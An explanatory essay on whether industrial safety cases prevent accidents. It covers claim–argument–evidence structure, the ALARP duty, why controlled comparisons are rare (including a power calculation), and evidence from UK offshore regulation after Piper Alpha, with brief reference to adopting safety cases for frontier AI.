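# Do Safety Cases Prevent Accidents? The Evidence from Industry and What It Implies for Frontier AI

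## What a safety case is and how it is meant to prevent accidents

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The system might be a nuclear reactor, an oil platform, a military aircraft or a hospital infusion pump. In several industries, British law requires the company that runs the system to write a safety case, which a regulator examines. Engineers call the argument an "assurance case" when it also covers other properties, such as security. AI developers and governments are now adopting the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Older industries have used safety cases for decades, so we can ask whether they had fewer accidents as a result.

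### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence procedure, repeats a widely quoted definition from a British defence standard. Under this definition, the argument must be structured, rest on evidence and be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". It also has to show that the system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting, so if either changes, the argument may fail. The ministry also distinguishes the safety case, which is all of this material, from the safety case report, which summarises it. For some older nuclear plants, the full case runs to thousands of documents.

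Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides a case into three parts. The claim is what someone wants to establish about the system. The evidence consists of facts such as calculations, test results and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, usually by supporting a large claim with smaller ones and the smallest directly with evidence. Ordinary technical standards mostly list the evidence an engineer must produce and leave the reasoning unstated, so a safety case adds the written argument. Even a good argument makes its claim very likely rather than proving it, because nobody can examine every circumstance a system will meet.

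A small invented example shows how the parts fit. A plant keeps liquid ammonia in a steel vessel. On top sits a relief valve, which opens by itself when the pressure gets too high. The owner's case might look like this:

- Top claim: the vessel will not burst while it holds ammonia at this plant.
  - Smaller claim: the walls can hold 30 bar. Evidence: the design calculation, the record of a water-pressure test at 30 bar, and last year's measurements of wall thickness.
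  - Smaller claim: the pressure cannot rise above 22 bar, because ammonia escapes faster than it boils.
    - The strongest heat source boils off at most 2 kilograms of ammonia a second. Evidence: a heat calculation.
    - The relief valve starts to open at 20 bar and, fully open at 22 bar, lets out 3 kilograms a second. Evidence: the maker's capacity certificate, and a test record from March, when a technician put the valve on a bench and it opened at 20.1 bar.

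The argument is that a vessel bursts only if the pressure inside exceeds what the walls can hold, and 22 is less than 30. But the vessel could still burst even if all the evidence here is true. The bench test shows that the relief valve opened at the right pressure, but not that ammonia can reach it in the plant. Plants often have a second, hand-operated valve between the vessel and the relief valve, so that fitters can work on the relief valve without emptying the vessel. If someone leaves this isolation valve shut, the relief valve cannot protect the vessel. The case above depends on the unstated assumption that the isolation valve is open.

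That assumption has failed in practice. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Heat exchanger rupture and ammonia release in Houston, Texas* (2011) describes an accident at a Goodyear rubber plant. On 10 June 2008 operators shut the isolation valve beneath a relief valve so that maintenance workers could replace a burst safety disk. The workers finished by about 4:30 in the afternoon, but nobody reopened the valve. The next morning an operator closed another valve, which cut off the automatic pressure control, and sent steam through the equipment to clean the pipes. The steam heated the trapped ammonia until the heat exchanger's steel shell ruptured at about 7:30. Debris killed one worker, and six others were injured. The investigation does not mention a safety case, so the accident does not test one. It does suggest that the invented case is weak in two places, the assumption about the valve and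 the heat calculation, which could easily leave out cleaning steam if it were based on normal production.

The fix is to write the assumption down as a separate claim ("the isolation valve is open whenever the vessel can come under pressure") and find evidence for it, such as a lock on the valve and a signed check after each repair. Rushby sees little logical difference between an assumption and any other supporting claim, because the top claim depends on both being true, but in practice people check the claims they have written down.

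### Rules, goals and "reasonably practicable"

Safety cases belong to goal-setting regulation, which states the safety result a company must achieve and leaves the company to choose and justify the means. Prescriptive regulation instead states which equipment or procedures the company must use. Peter Wilkinson, who had regulated safety cases in Britain before moving to the Australian government, gives an example of each in *Safety Cases* (2002). The Factories Act 1961 set a goal, that "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", but left open which parts and how. British rules of 1965 were prescriptive. Nobody could use a power press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Wilkinson adds that many people credited the power press rules, along with active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents, though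 he doubted that anyone had done the research to isolate the cause.

Prescriptive rules can coincide with large safety improvements. In an 1899 assessment of British boiler law cited by Rushby, there were 561 boiler explosions and 636 deaths in the decade ending in 1875, compared with 317 explosions and 185 deaths in the decade ending in 1895, even though factories were running their boilers at much higher pressures. The assessment credited better design, operation and manufacture, so it is unclear how much the law contributed. The usual complaint about detailed rules is that they are written to prevent the last accident and fit new technology badly. They can also lead to disputes over whether a rule applies. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, describes how BP fought a proposed $87 million fine over its Texas City refinery. In a dispute over relief valves, BP argued that the industry's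 performance standard was only a recommended practice, and that existing valves at most US refineries did not meet it either.

Hopkins thinks that defence would fail under a general duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The duty goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, which required mine owners to weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An owner may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. A company may therefore have to pay for a measure that costs more than its benefit, and the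 larger the risk, the more the cost may exceed the benefit before the company can leave the measure out.

The owner of the ammonia vessel might consider a second relief valve, linked to the first so that one of them is always open to the vessel. The owner would have to fit it or show that the cost was out of all proportion to the reduction in risk. Inspectors usually settle such questions by looking at recognised good practice. Where a technology is too new to have any, HSE expects a direct comparison of the risk and the sacrifice needed to reduce it, sometimes with a formal cost-benefit analysis. HSE accepts that accidents will sometimes happen even where a company has met the ALARP test.

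The company with these legal duties is called the duty holder. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, that is the operator of a production platform, or the owner of an installation that does not produce, such as a mobile drilling rig. A safety case becomes "current" under those regulations only once the authorities have accepted it. Under nuclear law, nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence. According to *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the standard licence requires an adequate safety case that identifies the limits needed for safe operation.

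A safety case regime becomes partly prescriptive once the regulator accepts a case. Wilkinson explains that the duty holder then commits an offence if it runs the installation differently from how the case describes, so the company has in effect written its own binding rules. The regulator's inspectors then check the site against the case. These checks are needed because, in Wilkinson's experience, some well-run installations submitted poor cases and some poor installations submitted flattering ones.

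A safety case regime is a system of law that combines a duty to write a safety case with a regulator's examination of it. Hopkins argues that such a regime works only with a competent, independent and well-funded regulator, a workforce that takes part, and a general duty such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company or ministry can also write a safety case and approve it internally, without any of these. Evidence about such documents may reveal little about a full regime, and vice versa.

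### From nuclear sites to AI

The British nuclear industry began using safety cases for its designs in the 1950s, after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation of 1965 made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued more generally that whoever creates a risk should control it and that regulations should set goals. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. That year an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and in 1976 a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin. A European directive drew on British thinking, and from 1984 British manufacturers with major chemical hazards had to write safety reports, which are effectively safety cases. The use of explicit, step-by-step arguments in safety cases also came from the nuclear industry. Rushby recounts that in the late 1970s, engineers considering an American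 reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system found no good way to fit computers into the old narrative style of case.

Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases later, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. The first offshore regulations date from 1992, and the *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced them. Railway operators had to produce safety cases from 1994, as the government privatised the network. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six industries, reports that the Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its purchasing standard in 1996. The US Food and Drug Administration began to ask makers of infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's bloodstream, for a safety case. Frontier AI is the latest field to adopt them.

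### The routes to fewer accidents, and to more

A document does not hold a vessel together. If a safety case prevents an accident, it does so because somebody acts differently, and there are five main ways that could happen:

- The analysis uncovers a hazard that the duty holder did not know about.
- The duty holder pays for a fix that it would otherwise have put off or never made.
- The regulator challenges the case and forces a change to the equipment or to the way people run it.
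- Operators use the document to keep the system within its safe limits.
- The regulator refuses the case, and the unsafe system does not run.

Wilkinson believes that most of the benefit comes from preparing the case, before the regulator reads it. He describes a 1970s oil platform that its owner had modified to take a pipeline from another field. While preparing the case, the operator realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. Another operator, expecting the regulations, built a separate structure for its living quarters and joined it to the main platform by a 70-metre bridge, long enough to allow for the predicted effects of a ruptured pipe. These physical changes make the first two routes believable, but Wilkinson is a supporter of safety cases who chose the examples himself, and he gives no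 count of the cases that changed nothing.

Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, likewise thought that a safety case should first assure the operator and only secondarily satisfy the regulator. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for nuclear inspectors issued in June 2026, still calls the duty holder the "prime user". But operators and regulators want different things from a safety case. Wilkinson recalls that HSE inspectors at first pressed for great detail so that they could judge and enforce a case, and the documents grew until they risked being of little use to the people on the platform. This weakens the fourth route in particular.

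A safety case could also make an accident more likely, in two ways:

- People trust the document and stop looking for dangers it has missed.
- Engineers' time and the company's money go into writing the document instead of making the system safer.

Supporters of the method are familiar with both worries. ONR reprints a list of traps by Tim Kelly, a safety case specialist at the University of York. Kelly warned of elaborate diagrams that leave writers and readers overconfident, and of "spending a lot of money to produce a document" that does nothing for safety. The inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft later called the result "paper safety". Rushby, who favours safety cases, worries that a document meant to show that a system is safe is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

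Quantitative risk assessments, which calculate how often accidents are likely and how many people they would kill, can create the same false confidence. Wilkinson describes a gas platform where the main export pipeline ran through a corridor next to the living quarters. The risk assessment supported making no changes. Good engineering practice favored changes, and the platform ended up with stronger blast walls, stronger pipe supports and a system to release the gas pressure automatically.

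## Why there are almost no controlled comparisons

Wilkinson's platforms show that writing a safety case can lead a company to change a design. The worries about overconfidence and wasted effort are also plausible. To learn which effect is larger, someone would have to compare accidents with and without safety cases while holding other things roughly equal, and almost nobody has done this.

### What the literature reviews found

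In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) looked for research showing that effort put into safety cases improves safety more than the same effort put into something else. They found very little and call the evidence base "poor". All three work at the University of York, where Kelly and others developed much of the modern method, so they had no obvious motive to play the evidence down. They warn that the field "risks a crisis of legitimacy", but add that weak evidence is no reason to assume safety cases have no value.

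The fullest earlier attempt is a NASA report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and identified seven claimed benefits. A conference talk by Winstead (2025), *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security*, summarised their verdict on each. None of the seven mentions accidents, though several of the benefits could affect accidents indirectly.

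| Claim about assurance cases | Verdict, as Winstead summarises it | Possible link to accidents |
|---|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Well founded in history and expert consensus | Depends on what "succeed" means |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Easily substantiated | Engineers may find a hazard they would have missed |
| They allocate responsibility better | Appears well backed | Somebody clearly owns each hazard |
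| They organise information better | True with caveats, since the notation can make them hard to read | Reviewers may spot gaps |
| They meet modern certification challenges | Largely well supported, especially for complex or new technology | Mainly about approval |
| They offer an efficient path to certification | Maybe, once an organisation has experience | About the cost of approval |
| They are a practical way to establish due diligence | Appears well founded | About showing that a company took care |

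The first claim comes closest to the question, but "success" could mean that a project won approval, that the engineers found the work useful, or that nobody was hurt. The verdicts also sound much more favourable than York's. The two reviews mostly differ over what should count as evidence. Habli and colleagues object that the NASA findings rest entirely on interviews and published literature, very little of which is systematic empirical work.

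Expert opinion is some evidence, because experts have seen how projects change while a safety case is being written. But an engineer who has worked on twenty safety cases has never seen the same projects without them, and so cannot identify the accidents they prevented. Published accounts of successful projects, which Habli and colleagues describe as "little more than detailed anecdotes", have the same weakness.

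Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, tried to turn such claims into testable hypotheses. Their general form is that one kind of argument gives some person more of some benefit than an alternative does. For the ammonia vessel, one such hypothesis might be that inspectors who read a written argument notice the unstated assumption about the isolation valve more often than inspectors who read only the certificates and test records. A researcher could test that in an afternoon with a few dozen inspectors, and researchers have run some experiments on reviewers. A positive result would not show that fewer vessels burst. Habli and colleagues also complain that the form leaves out the type of system and its setting, and that Graydon's many small hypotheses do not combine into one account of how safety cases work.

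### How many accidents a comparison needs

Suppose that safety cases halve the rate of major accidents, and that researchers try to detect this by counting accidents. A government lets them randomly assign installations to two equal groups, one with safety cases and one without, which is a far better experiment than anyone will ever get. By convention, the researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the halving if it is real (the power).

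Let μ be the number of accidents expected in the group without safety cases over the whole study. The other group then expects μ/2. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The difference between the two counts therefore has

- a mean of μ − μ/2 = 0.5μ
- a variance of μ + μ/2 = 1.5μ, and so a standard deviation of √(1.5μ).

A result is significant at the 5% level if the difference is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. For the study to pass that line 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it, or 2.80 in all:

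0.5μ = 2.80 × √(1.5μ)

Squaring both sides gives 0.25μ² = 7.84 × 1.5μ, so μ = 11.76 / 0.25, or about 47. Two other common approximations, which compare the square roots or the logarithms of the counts, give 46 and 49. So the group without safety cases needs roughly 45 to 50 expected accidents.

At one major accident per 1,000 installation-years, a group would take 47,000 installation-years to have 47 accidents. With 300 installations in each group, the study would last about 157 years.

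The answer depends heavily on the size of the effect. If safety cases prevented 90% of accidents, the same formula gives about 11 expected accidents and 35 years. If they prevented 20%, which might still be well worth the money, it gives about 350 accidents and nearly 1,200 years.

A more realistic study might last ten years. We would then expect 3 accidents in the group without safety cases and 1.5 in the group with them. Even though safety cases had halved the risk, there is about a one in three chance that the group with them would have at least as many accidents as the group without. The chance of a statistically significant result in their favour would be only about 2%. So a finding that accident figures from a small industry show no significant benefit is almost no evidence against safety cases, and it is no evidence for them either.

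One way around this problem is to count precursor events, which are more frequent and less harmful but could have grown into a major accident. If gas leaks are a hundred times as common as explosions, the 157 years shrink to about 19 months. This assumes that whatever reduces leaks also reduces explosions, but a safety case might well prevent many small leaks and still miss the one combination of failures that destroys the platform.

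### The other obstacles

The random groups in that calculation are hypothetical. Governments that require safety cases usually require them of a whole industry, which leaves no similar companies without safety cases to compare. Researchers instead compare the years before and after the law. The law often follows a disaster, so the "before" period ends at an unusually bad moment, and some improvement would be likely even if the law did nothing. Companies also replace equipment and managers after a disaster, and governments often reorganise or expand the regulator. Each of these changes is a confounder, meaning it could also explain a fall in accidents.

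Comparing companies that chose to write safety cases with companies that did not is hardly better. Graydon and Holloway discuss this problem for software standards in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*. Careful developers may both follow a standard and build safe systems, so the two may be correlated even if the standard contributes nothing. Several people at the 2014 workshop behind the paper thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

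Medical researchers deal with such differences by enrolling hundreds of patients with the same disease. Engineers rarely build the same railway signalling system twice, and the type of system may matter more than the type of safety argument. Habli and colleagues doubt that senior managers would pay to do the safety work on one project in two different ways. They also think that tightly controlling the setting could make the result less useful, because researchers also want to know how a safety case works in a real organisation with its own deadlines and politics.

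Much of the relevant data is private. Graydon and Holloway note that companies may refuse to release defect and incident records for fear that competitors will copy them or that someone will use the records in a lawsuit. Even if released, the records may not be comparable, since one firm may log every fault and another only those found after early testing. Few complete safety cases are public, and research funding for such questions is scarce.

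People also disagree about what a safety case is. If engineers simulate a hazard, change the design and then cite the simulation in the safety case, it is unclear whether to credit the improvement to the safety case or to the simulation. Habli and colleagues see no firm boundary between the case and the rest of the safety work. A supporter can credit the case with every analysis it mentions, while a critic can say that good engineers would have done those analyses anyway. Two studies of the same project could reach opposite conclusions just by drawing the boundary in different places.

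### Studying how a safety case would work

For these reasons, Habli and colleagues want researchers to study how safety cases work, not only whether they do. Most claims about safety cases are what they call variance theories, which hold that one thing varies with another, for example that awareness of risk varies with the use of safety cases. They also want process theories, which set out the steps by which a safety case changes what people do and, eventually, the outcomes.

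A process theory for the ammonia vessel might be that an engineer writing the safety case has to state that the isolation valve is open, and a reviewer asks how anyone knows. The owner then fits a lock and adds a signed check to the repair procedure, and the fitters still use both five years later. A rival theory might be that a consultant writes the case after the design is finished, nobody at the plant reads it, and managers take its acceptance as proof that the valve is fine.

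Researchers can tell these theories apart by checking whether design changes came before or after the written argument, what reviewers asked for, and whether the lock is on the valve. They can check these things at every site, so a study of a few dozen sites could be informative, whereas explosions are too rare for counting them to help.

Habli and colleagues give a practical reason to compare rival theories rather than test one against the hypothesis of no effect. A safety case almost certainly has some effect, if only by taking money from other safety work, so one that does nothing useful may leave a system less safe. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and prominent critic, has suggested that safety cases could do harm even apart from their cost. It is more useful to ask whether, and in which circumstances, safety cases work better than other uses of the same effort.

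They sketch a study of aircraft software to show what this would involve. The study would compare a safety case written as a structured diagram, a detailed log of hazards, and the ordinary paperwork for the aviation standard DO-178C. It would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess whether each approach improved engineers' understanding and control of how software failures contribute to hazards, and safety reports from five years of operation to assess whether software-related events fell. A more rigorous argument might make little difference to a conventional wheel-braking system but help with an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. Too much formal logic might do harm by making communication harder and hiding doubts that are difficult to formalise. They offer these only as hypotheses, and concede that the study would be expensive and that industry might not fund it.

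Graydon and Holloway point out that testing the conditions a method needs to work can expose a failure but cannot prove success, because some other necessary condition may be missing. For example, finding that nobody at a plant ever opens the safety case would be evidence that it does not prevent accidents by helping operators keep within safe limits. Even if everybody read it, we still would not know how many accidents it prevents.

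Researchers have mostly kept proposing new methods instead of running controlled comparisons. Some want to calculate how much confidence a safety argument deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, reports that proponents usually offer an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, and seldom run a controlled experiment or check the historical record. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) proposed a writing process meant to counter confirmation bias, after-the-fact arguments, and the treatment of safety cases as paperwork. These are the right problems to work on, but a worked example cannot show whether the process solves them. There appears to be no controlled comparison of accident rates from 2025 or 2026, and Winstead's 2025 case for the method still relied on the 2017 NASA review.

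### Are the alternatives better supported?

It would be unfair to hold safety cases to a standard of evidence that no alternative meets. Some critics prefer detailed standards written for one industry, such as those in civil aviation. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software, such as ensuring that every high-level requirement is accurate and unambiguous. Like most technical standards, it does not require a written argument. In a talk, Rushby (2016) judged that the approach "seems to work", since no aircraft incident had come from errors in implementing the software, although several had come from faults in its requirements.

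This pattern makes some sense, because DO-178C is mainly about whether software meets its requirements. Engineers use a separate analysis of the whole aircraft to decide whether those requirements are safe. But Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, found "little compelling evidence" that standards of this kind are effective overall. They are not persuaded by aviation's good record, which could also come from careful companies, good pilots or thorough accident investigation. Nobody has properly measured the link between following the standard and having fewer accidents. Measuring it would be hard because accidents are rare, the standards have changed over the years and some assessors are said to be lenient.

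They also suggest that a standard might work mainly by giving certifiers leverage. Developers who fear a refusal may use better practices, and a certifier can demand a safer design before signing. A competent certifier could do this even with a mediocre standard. A regulator with the power to refuse a safety case has the same leverage, so some of the benefit people attribute to standards or safety cases may come from the regulator.

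The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, created in 1963 after the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard, has a more striking record. It focuses on keeping water out of the hull and getting a flooding submarine back to the surface. For the parts needed to do this, the Navy sets fixed requirements, requires documents proving the quality of materials and workmanship, and conducts regular audits. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, and only one since. That submarine was *Scorpion*, lost in 1968, which the Navy had not certified under SUBSAFE.

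Chance is unlikely to explain those totals. If the yearly rate had stayed the same, a split as favourable as 16 losses in 48 years and 1 in the next 40 would happen about once in 2,000 tries. But most of the 16 losses came before the end of the Second World War, in much older types of boat. Between then and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three: *Cochino* after a battery fire in 1949, *Stickleback* after a collision in 1958, and *Thresher*. Going from three losses in 18 years to one in 40 is still an improvement, but a split that favourable would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The loss of *Thresher* is also what prompted the programme, and the other two losses did not begin with the kind of flooding that SUBSAFE mainly guards against.

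The SUBSAFE record is still more encouraging than most because the Navy had lost no certified submarine in four decades. Strict requirements and audits could explain this, but so could improvements in the submarines themselves. The main alternatives to safety cases have good safety records but, like safety cases, lack controlled evidence, so nobody can conclude from these records that they prevent more accidents than safety cases would.

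### The nearest controlled studies

Economists have had more success studying a related kind of law, management-based regulation, which requires a company to analyse its own risks and plan how to reduce them. The Transportation Research Board, part of the US National Academies, reviewed such rules in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). Its committee of 14 experts studied pipeline and offshore regulation in four countries and found that claims about the merits of different types of regulation were "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research was lacking. Management-based rules rest on the presumption that steady attention to risk makes catastrophes less likely, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically".

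The committee still thought these rules could suit complex, site-specific risks if the regulator can enforce them and the companies can do the analysis. It also recommended that regulators and industry track precursor events. It said this data can help a regulator see whether a rule is changing anything, but may not follow the risk of major accidents closely enough to set enforceable targets.

The best comparison of this sort comes from pollution regulation. During the 1990s, 14 US states required manufacturing plants that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) compared changes at just over 31,000 plants in states with and without these rules. Plants subject to the rules made larger cuts in their toxic releases, measured in pounds, and were more likely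 to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

This is evidence that a legal duty to analyse and plan can change what companies do. It supports the first two ways a safety case might prevent accidents, which are finding a problem and paying to fix it. Bennear could also compare plants over the same years, which removes national trends that would distort a before-and-after study. But states chose their own laws, and plants reported their own releases. A company also emits chemicals every year and can save money by wasting less of them, whereas it may run for decades without an explosion and see no return on a plan to prevent one.

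The number of plants also matters. At one major accident per 1,000 plant-years, 31,000 plants split evenly into two groups would produce the 47 expected accidents in about three years. Offshore oil, where Britain made its best-known attempt to prevent disasters with safety cases, has only a few hundred installations.

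## British offshore oil and gas after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, took a safety valve off a pump and covered the hole with a loosely fitted metal plate. When another pump failed that evening, the night crew started the first one, not knowing that its valve was missing. Condensate, a light, flammable liquid, escaped past the plate and exploded. The fire then burst pipelines carrying gas from neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom died from smoke in the living quarters.

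Britain responded by requiring a safety case for every offshore installation. HSE and a few outside researchers have since tried to measure what difference this made.

### The Cullen inquiry and the 1992 regulations

At the time of the disaster, the Department of Energy enforced offshore safety, mostly through detailed prescriptive rules. A government committee had recommended in 1980 against moving the job to HSE, according to *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, economists at the University of Aberdeen. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended the move. His report came out on 12 November 1990 with 106 recommendations, according to Barrell (1992), and the government accepted them at once. HSE took over enforcement, and operators had to prepare safety cases.

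The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 came into force on 31 May 1993. Each duty holder had to show HSE that its management systems were good enough to comply with the law, and that it had reduced the risk of major accidents to as low as reasonably practicable or had definite plans to do so. HSE received cases for all 216 existing installations by the deadline of 30 November 1993. After 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation unless HSE had accepted its case.

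A great deal else changed in the same years:

- Companies did not wait for the inquiry to finish. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* describes "a vast amount" of new safety equipment going onto platforms before anyone knew what Cullen would recommend.
- Regulations of 1989 required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, which limit how much gas can feed a fire.
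- HSE replaced the Department of Energy as regulator in 1991.
- Further regulations in 1995 and 1996 covered fire, explosion, emergency response and the design of installations and wells.

A simple comparison of accidents before and after would measure all of this together.

### What companies and workers reported in 1995

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) combined five studies. HSE did two itself and paid a research company at the University of Aberdeen to do the other three, partly so that people would speak more frankly.

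The Aberdeen researchers interviewed managers at 21 duty holders: 16 oil and gas companies and five drilling companies. Nine of the 21 acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 said the main influence was Cullen's report. One manager called the arrival of the regulations a "happy coincidence" because the company was already changing its management for business reasons.

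Nine out of 21 could be an underestimate. Cullen's report had recommended safety cases, so a company that acted on the report in 1991 may have been preparing for the regulations without thinking of it that way. It could also be an overestimate, because managers have little reason to tell a regulator's researchers that the regulator's main law made no difference. Managers generally supported the regulations, although many complained about paperwork. Drilling companies were the least convinced. They said the rules had been a response to a fire on a production platform and did not suit their work.

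The researchers also handed out questionnaires to workers flying offshore and got 1,102 back. When asked about the rule that every installation must have an accepted safety case, 72% said it made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks, and only eight people felt less confident. More than 90% could pick out a correct definition of a safety case, but nearly a quarter believed it was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, and more than a fifth thought HSE was responsible for writing it. Few had helped prepare one.

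The 72% could reflect platforms becoming safer, or official approval reassuring workers about platforms that had not changed, and the survey results cannot show which. The confusion about who writes a safety case is more informative. A safety case is supposed to help the people who run an installation keep it within safe limits, but in 1995 many of them did not know who wrote it.

### Where the money went

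The same companies estimated what the law had cost them. Scaled up to the whole industry, their estimates came to between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, about half of what the industry had spent on safety because of Piper Alpha and Cullen's report. Much of the other half went on the emergency shutdown valves, which had cost the surveyed companies £465 million by 1992. Many companies warned that it was hard to separate one kind of safety spending from another.

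One worry about safety cases is that they divert money from safety into documents. Nineteen companies gave HSE's researchers a breakdown that suggests otherwise:

| Spending attributed to the regulations, 1992–95 | £ million |
|---|---|
| Preparing the safety cases | 134.5 |
| Temporary refuges, where people can shelter from fire and smoke | 201.7 |
| Moving or separating living quarters | 120.5 |
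| Emergency shutdown and subsea isolation valves | 77.5 |
| Gas detection | 69.7 |
| Fire protection | 42.0 |
| Evacuation, escape and rescue | 27.9 |
| Other physical work | 240.3 |
| Management systems, safety staff, training and work permits | 56.7 |
| **Total, including £0.3 million of other costs** | **971.0** |

About 14% of the money went on preparing the safety cases and 80% on physical work. Only six of the oil companies had counted their managers' time, and the researchers thought about £100 million of it went uncounted across the industry. Even if these 19 companies had spent all of that on paperwork, physical work would still have made up nearly three-quarters of their total spending.

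This is the best evidence from the period that the regime led companies to pay for fixes, and the fixes were sensible given how people had died on Piper Alpha. Some of the work would probably have happened anyway. The companies themselves decided what to attribute to the regulations, and a manager who wanted to build a new refuge in 1994 had good reason to record it as safety case compliance.

HSE expected the law to bring benefits worth between £2.6 billion and £4.6 billion over 15 years. Only £1.1 billion of that was to come from a lower risk of catastrophe, and the rest from fewer everyday accidents as management improved. HSE's lowest estimate of the cost over the same period was £1.55 billion, so reducing the risk of another Piper Alpha would not by itself have covered the cost. By 1995 companies could identify less than £20 million in financial benefits, though HSE had expected them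 to be modest at first.

### What HSE's questions changed

When HSE's assessors had a serious concern about a safety case, they sent the company an issue note. A Level 1 note meant that HSE could not accept the case until the company resolved the issue, and a Level 2 note meant that the issue might prevent acceptance. By the end of March 1995 HSE had sent 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes, and companies had resolved all but 43 of them.

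Some of the notes led to changes. The owner of one floating production platform replaced six mooring lines after HSE asked about a catastrophic failure of the moorings. The owner of one drilling rig could not show how it would pump out the rig's lower hull after a flood, and agreed to fit more valve controls and a backup battery. On another rig, HSE questioned whether people could reach the lifeboats during a fire, and the owner promised heat protection along the route. These changes cost from £10,000 to £8 million.

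One drilling rig left the British market. HSE told its owner that the safety case did not show the risks to be tolerable and that the owner had not committed to upgrading the rig, and the owner withdrew the case. This is a rare documented example of a regime keeping an installation it considered unsafe out of service, although the rig may have gone to work in another country.

HSE examined all the issue notes for a small sample of safety cases. About 10% of the notes had led to tangible improvements, meaning changes to the engineering or significant changes to management. Another 45% led the company to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% ended when it supplied more information, so these notes changed only the document or HSE's understanding of it. Wilkinson gave no count of the safety cases that changed nothing.

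One in ten may still be a reasonable rate. If the sample was typical, the 588 serious notes led to around 60 improvements when HSE had finished assessing only 92 installations. HSE also argued that companies fixed problems in advance because they knew an assessor would ask about them, and thought this effect might be larger than the direct effect of assessment. That is plausible, but HSE could not measure it. Assessment did less for new platforms. HSE was concerned that some companies had submitted their design cases too late for its comments to influence the project much.

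### The 70% fall in calculated risk

The most impressive number in the interim evaluation is a fall of about 70% in the risk of death. HSE took it from 13 safety cases that gave enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. For each installation, the calculation is:

expected deaths per year = 2 × people on board × each person's yearly risk of death

One steel platform from 1978 had 155 people on board, each with a calculated risk of death of 3.9 in 1,000 a year. A second crew is on leave ashore at any time, so the number of people at risk is doubled, giving 2 × 155 × 0.0039, or about 1.2 expected deaths a year. The planned work would reduce the risk to 0.83 in 1,000, or about 0.26 expected deaths a year. For all 13 installations together, HSE put the total at 4 deaths a year before the work and 1.19 after it.

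The companies and their contractors had calculated both numbers rather than observed them, and much of the work was still to come. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. Expected deaths on the other ten still fell by about half, from roughly 0.9 a year to 0.4. HSE added that the companies were rebuilding the three old platforms partly for commercial reasons, and that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause of the reduction.

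British regulators treated a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death as the most that a worker should face. Seven of the 13 installations started above that limit, and the planned work would bring six of those seven below it. The exception was a small platform that people only visited, where the work would not change the risk. HSE did not discuss this pattern in the figures. Perhaps the limit made owners spend money until their platforms were tolerable, or perhaps some analysts adjusted their assumptions until they got an answer that HSE could accept. Outsiders could not check, because companies did not publish their safety cases. Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, complained about this secrecy in Hazards' *Rotten example* (2011), a magazine article critical of the British system.

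HSE thought that many errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. An error cancels out if it affects both numbers equally, as an inflated estimate of how often pipes leak would, but a mistake about how much good a new refuge or valve will do remains because it affects only the "after" number.

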